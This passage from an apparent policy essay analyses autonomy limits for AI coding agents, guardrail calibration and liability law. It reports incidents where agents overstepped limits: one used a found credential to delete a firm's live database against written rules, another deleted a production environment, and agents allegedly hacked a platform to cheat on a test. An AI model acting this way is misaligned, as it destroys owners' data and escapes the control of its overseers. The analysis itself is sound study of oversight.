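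The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People with long sessions may have differed from the rest, but the drop fits older research on repeated warnings. So a guardrail author can be both too cautious and too lax with the same setting. An online shop that has its staff review every £15 refund delays honest customers, and it may also leave the staff too bored to notice the £1,900 fraud.

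Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they had less reason to read each prompt than an engineer guarding an employer's database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how real engineers perform. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

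Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in his commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any check could catch a malicious program disguised as a routine step in running a project's tests.

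Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users choose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. Riskier work in manual mode may explain part of the difference.

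Other researchers have also found weak human review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to judge the request. These are counts of accidents, so they don't measure how often either problem leads to one.

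Writing the rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some relied on automatic review, and some wrote a policy beforehand. The policies blocked fewer of the agent's overreaching actions than either of the other methods did. A person who writes a policy has to imagine the agent's mistakes before seeing any, as does the employee who enters a refund limit.

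### What experience teaches

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of this growth may come from cautious people no longer using the product, and some from users discovering a setting they would have chosen on the first day if they had known about it.

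Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That can work well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it does little to prevent a deletion that takes a few seconds.

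Experience could make people too lax even if they bear all the harm themselves. Suppose prompts take a programmer 30 hours a year, and reading them carefully prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in ten years and destroy 500 hours of work. The expected loss without prompts is 50 hours a year, so the prompts are worth keeping. But nine in ten programmers who switch them off will get through the first year without an accident and save 30 hours, so their own experience will give them good reason to think the prompts were a waste of time.

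The coding data look most like this case, because people feel the friction every day and most of them have never seen the harm. Liability could correct the error only if the programmer thought of a possible lawsuit or reprimand more readily than of the accident itself.

### Whether agents get too little autonomy

Anthropic also argues that people give agents too little autonomy, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady across model releases, which suggests that existing models could already have worked alone for longer. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

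Anthropic's comparison with outside tests is weaker evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the Claude model of the time could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. The model would also fail half of these tasks, so whether it should try them alone depends on how much harm a failure would do. The median turn of about 45 seconds doesn't prove caution, because many tasks are short.

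Anthropic has an interest in finding an overhang, because more autonomy means more use of its product. Still, its other data suggest that many deployers do restrict their agents. The firm examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. An AI model made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. If they are roughly right, people who had to approve every action would mostly be checking for mistakes that someone could undo.

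### When the developer's software gives the approval

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to make auto mode, its automatic check, the default for new sessions on its plans for individuals and teams, though users could still choose another mode. Previously, Anthropic had left the decision about each risky action to the user. Now its own software makes many of those decisions and could allow a disastrous command that no user approved, so Anthropic has become a guardrail author in a much fuller sense.

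Auto mode is stricter for sessions that used to begin with no prompts, and it sets aside the broad allow-rules that many users had written. But it may be laxer for users who read every prompt carefully. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that for them it is "arguably a regression".

The developer also had to choose how strict the check should be. In the early version that Anthropic describes, a fast filter looks at each action first, and a slower review reconsiders whatever the filter would block.

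| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by review | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic chose to use both stages. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 actions, the second stage avoids about 8,100 wrong blocks but lets through about ten more dangerous actions, or one for every 780 wrong blocks avoided. After a wrong block, the agent usually just tries another way to do the task. If each retry wastes half a minute, adding the second stage is worthwhile only if the average missed action does less damage than six and a half hours of lost time.

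That calculation omits a larger drawback of the strict setting. After 20 blocks in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. With the fast filter alone, it would reach that point after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 under both stages, which would make long unattended tasks impractical. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The right setting depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous and how bad it is, and both vary by customer.

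Anthropic's incentives here resemble those of the shop that keeps the savings but pays for only part of the harm. Customers notice immediately when the check wrongly blocks an action, and they may switch to a competitor. When the check misses a harmful action, most of the damage falls on the customer or on strangers. But Anthropic also risks its reputation, more so now that its own check approves the commands.

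Auto mode rolled out more slowly to large organisations. It remained optional on Enterprise plans to give administrators time to review it. Anthropic expected to make it their default within about a month, but in late October it was still promising to email them before the change. A large firm has more to lose from a deleted database, and its lawyers will want to know who approved the new setting. But the delay would also make sense without any fear of blame, since large organisations commonly review software changes.

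Nuro, a driverless-technology company, provides more direct evidence of legal concern. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that its engineers hated approval prompts, but that the company wouldn't let them skip the prompts because the legal and security risks were too great. One engineer began building a check that would approve routine actions automatically and send sensitive ones to a person. In this case, concern about liability seems to have encouraged more selective limits, not just stricter ones.

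At Gusto, a business-software company, an engineer uses auto mode for most work but approves each step himself when the agent can change live systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health requires approval before the agent messages other people. Both supervise the agent most closely when a mistake would affect someone else. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their care may not be typical.

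### Amazon's outage in December 2025

In mid-December 2025, an outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

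Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the outage as extremely limited and said no customers had contacted it about the problem. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a live environment.

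These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The agent may have made a bad choice that it could carry out only because it had excessive permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't mean a person would have made the same choice. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

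Amazon did not say who had configured the role. It called the outage "user error", which directed attention to an unnamed engineer and is consistent with Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, but it also acknowledged a fault in its access controls. Amazon had a commercial reason to defend Kiro, which it sells to other firms, and the anonymous employees may have had their own reasons to criticise it.

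The engineers were also under pressure to use the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of staff to use it every week and tracked adoption closely. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes an internal memo from November 2025 that urged engineers to use Kiro instead of competitors' tools. The target encouraged engineers to put speed ahead of caution, much as a manager who looks only at how fast the queue moves encourages a shop employee to rush.

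Employees responded to such measures. Amazon later closed an internal ranking of staff by their use of AI, and some employees told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb it. One cheated after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. This doesn't prove that the adoption target influenced the engineer in December, but a senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

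After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems customers use. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. The rule could be too cautious. If each review takes 15 minutes of a colleague's time and engineers make 10,000 requests a year, reviews take 2,500 hours a year. That would be hard to justify to prevent another brief outage of a spending tool, but it could easily be worthwhile if it prevented the same mistake in a service that thousands of businesses depend on.

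Amazon had further outages in March 2026, on its shopping site. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal page. It denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. Its public statements don't show that it had become more wary of its agents in general.

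### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. In late April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running one of Anthropic's models, had a credential problem while working in a test environment. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts how the agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the firm's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules that forbade this, but the credential still allowed it.

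Several parties had shaped that access. Somebody at PocketOS had left a powerful credential where the agent could read it, and Railway, the firm's cloud provider, had designed the process for creating credentials. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that narrower credentials existed but that the easiest path produced one with more access than the work required. People who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when software sent the same request directly, the deletion was immediate.

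Most headlines blamed a rogue AI, according to Brinsa. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane blames the agent, Railway and an industry that markets AI safety faster than it delivers it. Railway recovered the data and announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) that direct requests would now have the 48-hour delay too.

This remedy reduces the harm from a mistake without stopping the agent from doing useful work. If staff in the shop example could reverse half of the harm from wrong refunds, the harm curve would fall from x² to x²/2, and the calibrated limit would rise from £100 to about £133. Software developers seem to favour similar remedies. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for firmer boundaries, more visible actions or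 reversible actions.

PocketOS's business depended on its database, so the company already had a strong reason to protect it. Its customers suffered too, but its limit can't have been lax mainly because the loss would fall on someone else. A likelier explanation is that nobody there realised what the agent could do with the credential.

The same was true of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose story Nolan also tells. A setup mistake on a new laptop led Claude Code to treat his live website as safe to delete, and it deleted a database with years of course records. He later restored the data and blamed himself for having "over-relied on the AI agent" and for removing checks that should have prevented the deletion. Heavier liability would do little to make someone more careful when he already stands to lose years of work. It might have done more at Railway, which stood to lose far less than its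 customer from the deletion there and already had the remedy on its own website.

Railway acted within days of the public complaint, so blame may have improved its limit. But the firm could also have learned from the accident without fearing blame. It had already advertised reversible actions, and a customer's loss of a database was a good reason to close the gap regardless of press coverage.

### What incident reports leave out

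Firms and victims decide which incidents become public. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never published its internal report on the December outage, and the story emerged only because employees spoke to a newspaper. AWS publishes a full account of about one outage a year, according to The Stack. The PocketOS case became famous because the founder was angry and wrote about it. A firm that had only its own carelessness to blame for a similar loss might well have kept quiet.

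Reports of successes are just as selective. Anthropic describes three occasions when its automatic check prevented damage inside the company, including an attempt to publish an internal report on a public website. It would have had little reason to publicize cases where the check blocked useful work.

Even complete reporting of accidents would miss excessive caution. Suppose the limits on coding agents are too cautious at 300 firms and too lax at 100, and 5% of the lax firms lose a database in a given year. Journalists could then report five disasters from lax limits and none from cautious ones, although three times as many firms had limits that were too cautious.

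Agent logs could be used to estimate part of what the cautious firms lost, but only if someone reviewed whether the refusals were justified. At Gusto, the automatic check blocked something in roughly 10% of recent sessions, which the company takes as evidence that the check works. To find out whether it is also too cautious, Gusto would need to sample the blocked actions, identify those that would have been harmless, and count the hours engineers lost because they were blocked.

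## Liability of deployers and developers in current law and pending bills

PocketOS's founder blamed an AI agent, a cloud provider and the AI industry for the loss of the firm's database. A court can't make an agent pay, so a judge would have to choose among the firms involved, mostly under laws written without agents in mind. Legislators are now adding rules that specify more directly which firm is liable. In the case of the fraudster who used the online shop's £2,000 limit to get £1,900 of a trader's money, some of these rules would make the developer pay, some could make the shop pay, and several wouldn't apply.

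### What courts decide without a special statute

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. When the passenger asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay roughly C$800. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of a deployer being held responsible for its automated agent.

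In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. That reasoning would weaken the defence of a shop that relies on traders to notice its agent's mistakes. But Google both built and ran its system, so the court didn't have to divide liability between a developer and a deployer.

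### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has put the Air Canada result into law. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The trader still has to prove a breach of contract, carelessness or a defective product, and the shop can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the fraud or that the developer was more at fault.

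AB 316 probably has little effect on limits. For the mock juror who divided the AI's 15% of the fault among the other parties in proportion to their shares, it would lower the company's refund limit only from £143 to £136. The law may matter more to people who hand a decision to the agent so they can blame it. That is no longer a defence in California, although a manager may still accept it as an excuse.

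### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado enacted SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026 to replace its earlier AI act. The new act divides fault between the developer and the deployer in certain discrimination cases. It does not cover ordinary refund fraud, but other legislatures could extend this division of fault to AI agents in general.

Its effect would depend on how a court divides the fault. If the shop always pays half of each loss and the developer pays the rest, h is 0.5, and the shop sets a limit of £133, provided the developer's fee doesn't vary with the limit. Now suppose the shop's share depends on its conduct, and rises steadily from nothing at a limit of £0 to the whole loss at £200. The shop still pays half at £100, but a higher limit now raises both the loss and the shop's share of it, so the shop sets a limit no higher than £110.

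Dividing the loss by conduct also means neither firm pays for the other's mistakes, and Currie and MacLeod found that doctors took more care when liability followed their own conduct more closely. But if one firm can't pay its share, the trader bears part of the loss.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, objects to Colorado's law for a different reason. The law can hold AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when their customers use their systems. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026 and described by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the FTC argues that this liability gives developers a reason to alter their systems' outputs. The agency says that doing so without telling customers could be illegal deception, because customers expect accurate and objective answers.

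This would be a form of defensive practice that the deployer can't see. A developer worried about lawsuits might train its refund agent to refuse doubtful claims above £30 while the shop's settings page still showed £100. The agent would be too cautious even though the shop had chosen a calibrated limit. The FTC has identified an incentive, but that isn't evidence that developers act on it. An alteration that removes a real bias also improves the product. The FTC suggests clear disclosure as a way for companies to reduce their own legal risk, and it would at least let the shop look for another supplier.

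The agency's proposed statement, part of its work under chairman Andrew Ferguson, treats AI systems as tools for solving problems and providing information. If a tool does what it is told, the responsible party is whoever gave the instruction, or a firm that secretly built in another aim. This approach works well for a refund limit that somebody typed into a settings page, but it is less helpful when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to access.

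### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, which makes the developer strictly liable for harm from a defect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones.

The trader would get nothing under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data not used for work. It excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for business. A family whose home assistant deleted their photographs might have a claim.

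Where the directive applies, a deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control. Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and no contract can take away the victim's right to claim. The directive makes some allowance for suppliers in DuPont's position by letting a manufacturer that uses a small software firm's component agree not to recover the damages from that firm.

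Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it and, as Blycha and colleagues note, its ability to keep learning after sale. A developer that sells a home assistant able to delete files should expect some owners to give it access to everything they have. The directive therefore encourages cautious defaults in consumer products, such as keeping deleted files for 30 days, but it gives the online shop almost no reason to change its refund limit. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, so each country's own law still governs those claims.

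### Whether broad permissions count under the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI products. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Like every bill pending in Congress, it lapses unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the trader could sue for the £1,900. The defendant would normally be the developer. The trader would have to show that the developer was careless in its design or warnings, that the product did not match an express promise, or that it was defective and unreasonably dangerous. For a dangerous defect, the developer would be strictly liable, even to someone who had no contract with it.

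A deployer would face the same liability only if it made a "substantial modification" to the product or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. It must also alter the product's purpose, function or manner of use from what the developer designed, tested or intended.

Entering a £2,000 refund limit on a settings page is deliberate. But a developer whose page accepts that number has surely anticipated it, and the agent's task is still to pay refunds, even if they are large. Granting broad permissions would therefore seldom count. No court has interpreted these words, so the answers below are predictions.

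| What the shop does | Would it be liable as a developer? |
|---|---|
| Sets a £2,000 limit that the settings page allows | Very unlikely |
| Gives the agent a payment key with no limit | Unlikely, because the developer should expect customers to supply keys, and a key may not be part of the product |
| Rewrites the software to remove a compulsory approval step | Probably |
| Uses the refund agent to pay suppliers, which the instructions forbid | Probably, as intentional misuse |
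| Lowers the limit to £10 | No, because the bill exempts changes that only reduce a risk |

A shop that built its own agent would count as a developer under the bill, whose definition includes anyone who designs or codes the product. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) draws a similar line, counting a firm as a downstream developer if it gives a bought model further training or builds software around it, but not if it uses the model as it is. Under the bill, a shop that wanted to avoid liability would do better to buy a finished agent and not change its code, even if it then chose a very high limit.

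The developer could change some of these answers through its documentation. If it stated that the agent was for refunds of up to £100, a shop that knowingly set the limit at £2,000 would be much closer to intentional misuse. Adding that statement takes little effort, whereas removing the higher setting might lose customers, so a developer could write a cautious manual and leave the product lax. It could still be liable, since strict liability extends to products that are dangerous when people misuse them in a foreseeable way. Its defence of substantial modification works only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm.

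Under the bill, if the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer that neither modified nor misused the product. As in the earlier example, the shop then sets a limit of £200, or £100 if the developer can see the setting and charge for it. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, so the trader could probably still sue the shop for breach of contract. That risk might keep the limit below £200 even if the developer can't see the setting.

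If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the shop may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed, including for design mistakes the shop could not have found. The shop therefore has a reason to buy from a large, solvent developer, and to keep the limit low if it buys from an obscure one.

The bill's rule for harm that both firms helped cause is hard to interpret. It makes each firm "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused, although joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, omits the words about portions. If one firm can't pay, the other would have to make up the difference under the summary's wording, but the victim could bear that loss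 under the bill's.

For autonomy limits, the bill's weak incentive for deployers looks like a more serious fault than the problems critics have concentrated on. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) observes that courts had not yet decided liability in the chatbot cases that seem to lie behind the bill's findings. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that the bill would set American AI back. The bill would also apply to new lawsuits over harm that predates it. This can't change limits already set, but it gives firms choosing limits now another reason for uncertainty.

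### Bills on hacking, strict liability and catastrophes

Hawley has also introduced a bill on AI hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Senator Chris Murphy, as Graham (2026) reported on 1 October 2026 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, which requires proof of intent. Prosecutors can't easily prove intent when an agent breaks into a computer without being asked to.

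*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the fullest account of the bill's tests. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Roll Call describes the test for developers as reckless design, which would be harder to prove.

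The bill wouldn't help the trader, because a refund through a valid key isn't hacking. It could apply if the shop's agent found an administrator's password and used it to enter a trader's account. Because the operator's liability depends on what it knew, a shop that never tested its agent might be safer than one that tested it and found the problem. Developers wouldn't have that advantage, because they would also be liable for what they "should have known." Murphy has suggested prison for some executives, and no contract can transfer a prison sentence, so developers would have a strong reason to restrict hacking skills. They might also restrict skills that security teams need for legitimate tests.

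Representative Lori Trahan would go further in civil law. On 7 October 2026, she announced a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

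If the trader counts as a third party, the developer would have to pay the £1,900 however well it had designed the agent. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers can usually see the shop's limit, and would insist on a limit of £100 or charge for a higher one. If customers run the software themselves, the developer may not know the limit, but it could build in a cap, raise the price for everyone or stop selling to small shops, as DuPont stopped selling to implant makers. Strict liability for developers therefore suits hosted agents better than those that customers run themselves.

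Williams and colleagues similarly warn that regulation requiring developers to prevent risks from their customers' modifications may make developers overly restrictive. Developers also can't predict every modification, and customers may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks themselves.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, proposes strict liability only for disasters. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises its model bill, which would make developers of the most capable general-purpose models liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Deployers and users would be exempt, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that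 the AI acted on its own.

The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, which stay dangerous even when handled carefully. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence. Shavell's distinction between care and activity supports the comparison, because under a negligence rule a developer that took reasonable care with each model could release too many dangerous ones without owing damages. But strict liability deters only a firm that can pay. At $10 million a life, damages for 100,000 deaths would come to $1 trillion, more than almost any company could pay.

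The exemption for deployers weakens the proposal where permissions matter most. A power company that let an agent control the grid without any approvals would owe nothing under the model bill, although victims could still sue it for negligence. The proposal does not affect the refund limit.

The model bill would also cancel contracts that require others to reimburse a frontier developer. In a summary of a companion bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the model. Tsoy's result suggests that the developer could recover the same money through a higher fee. But a developer that charges a fixed fee in advance still has a financial reason to prevent accidents, which it would lose if it could bill its customers for them afterwards.

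### Lawsuits or new rules

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. According to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks also argues that existing law would work better than new rules.

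One argument for their position is that a court can consider a single firm's circumstances, while a fixed rule has to fit everyone. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, praised this flexibility at the Senate hearing that Roll Call covered. But he asked Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, and warned that laws requiring proof of intent might not work against AI agents.

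Existing law also leaves open which firm has to pay. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that would not hold developers responsible when a third party, such as the fraudster in the shop example, misuses their tools. If the developer owed nothing for a successful prompt injection, the loss would stay with the shop or the trader even when a better design would have prevented it.

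Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This could happen if nobody intended the crime and the firms involved took reasonable care, so they weren't negligent. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies legally responsible for their systems' conduct.

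This gap is smaller for people like the trader, who can sue the deployer for breach of contract. Someone whose computer is attacked by a stranger's agent has no contract with the deployer and will usually have to prove negligence. If such victims rarely succeed, h is close to zero for harm to outsiders, and the firms have little financial reason to limit that harm.

Strict liability would fill the gap, but Blycha and colleagues argue that it would discourage firms from using agents unless they also had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. This argument supports their own proposal, a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. The withdrawal of implant suppliers makes their concern plausible, at least for firms that earn little from agents.

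Three Harvard researchers would vary the liability rule according to how dangerous a system is and whether anyone controls it. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains their comparison with medieval English law on dogs. A low-risk chatbot with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for its mistakes. A high-risk system with an owner is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are like wolves. The refund agent is clearly a Pomeranian. Heavy liability could give owners a reason to abandon a dangerous system or hide that it is theirs.

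Congress may also override state AI laws. A Senate draft from September 2026 would do so and give AI firms a duty of care, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. An earlier draft, from Senator Marsha Blackburn, would also override state AI rules, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* reports that the draft would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. The final wording would determine whether AB 316 or Colorado's act survived.

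### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a series of alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including a break-in that July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a security test, and Farrar reports that they reached the internet and hacked the platform to cheat. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about safety. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* reported the allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result.

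People aren't liable in negligence for harm they couldn't reasonably have foreseen. OpenAI might argue that nobody expected agents to attack another company to cheat on a test. AB 316 should prevent OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense, but the company can still present evidence about foreseeability.

Blycha and colleagues argue that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and suffered severe burns in the explosion that followed. The House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable kind of injury, even if the explosion was not foreseeable.

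Liability therefore depends heavily on how the court describes the harm. A developer can easily foresee that an agent with strong hacking skills might attack a computer outside its test, but would find it much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would attack a particular platform to learn how to pass. If the court required foresight in that much detail, a developer would escape liability the first time agents went wrong in any new way, and limits would be most lax where agents are hardest to predict.

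Under the broader description, OpenAI could still win by showing that it took reasonable care. Suppose that stronger isolation for the test would have cut the chance of a $100 million attack by five percentage points, preventing $5 million in losses on average. Leaving it out would have been careless if it cost $2 million, but reasonable if it cost $10 million. So a ruling that such attacks are foreseeable would not force developers to stop every risky test.

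Blycha and colleagues also argue that published incidents put deployers on notice that agents may exceed their instructions. The shop could not have predicted the fraudster's wording, but retailers know about refund fraud, so the shop would struggle to argue that the £1,900 loss was unforeseeable. The OpenAI case won't show how to divide such a loss between a developer and a deployer, because OpenAI was testing its own agents. The court could also decide the case on OpenAI's public statements without ruling on foreseeability, or the parties could settle.

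### Negligence, strict and shared liability for agents

For everyday errors by an agent, the main drawback of negligence is that the victim has to find out what the limit was and prove that it was set carelessly, which few traders would do for £1,900. Strict liability spares victims most of that work. It works best when it falls on a firm that can see the limit, change it and pay compensation, such as the developer of a hosted agent or a large deployer that assembled its own.

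If liability is shared by fault, the parties also have to argue over each one's percentage, which could cost more than the refund. None of these rules compensates a customer for a week's wait caused by a limit that was too low, so only consumer law or the firm's own profits can discourage excessive caution.

The limits in the table are based on the shop's benefit and harm curves. Unless noted otherwise, they assume that victims file claims and that the liable firm can pay.

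| Rule | Party exposed | Predicted refund limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence with AB 316 (in force in California) | Any developer or deployer that was careless | £88 to £122, depending on how vague the standard is and how courts measure damages | Victims must prove carelessness |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (enacted) | Developer and deployer, according to fault | Unchanged, or about £110 if a similar rule covered refunds and the shop's share rose with its limit | Covers only certain discrimination cases |
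| EU Product Liability Directive (national laws due by 9 December 2026) | Developer, or a firm that substantially modifies the product | Unchanged, though consumer agents may get more cautious defaults | Excludes purely financial loss |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developer, and a deployer mainly for substantial modification, intentional misuse or an unreachable developer | £100 if the developer can see the limit and charge for it, up to £200 if not | Broad permissions seldom count against the deployer |
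| AI Agent Accountability Act (bill) | Developers without reasonable safeguards, and operators who knew of the danger | Unchanged, with tighter limits on hacking | Operators may prefer not to test |
| CLAIM Act (discussion draft) | Developer, even if careful | £100 if the developer can see the limit and charge for it, up to £200 if not | Developers may refuse small customers |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill (model legislation) | Developers of frontier models | Unchanged | Exempts deployers and ignores smaller harms |
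| Strict liability for the deployer (for comparison) | Deployer | £100, or £160 if it can pay for only a quarter of the harm | Small deployers may be unable to pay |

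## Named individuals, safe harbours and insurance

Most of these laws and bills would make a firm pay. A legislature can also penalise a named person inside the firm, excuse firms that follow an approved standard, or require firms to buy insurance. Any of these measures can change the refund limit, even if the rule on who owes the trader stays the same.

### Senior managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior British bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Every senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If something goes wrong in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable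 steps to prevent it.

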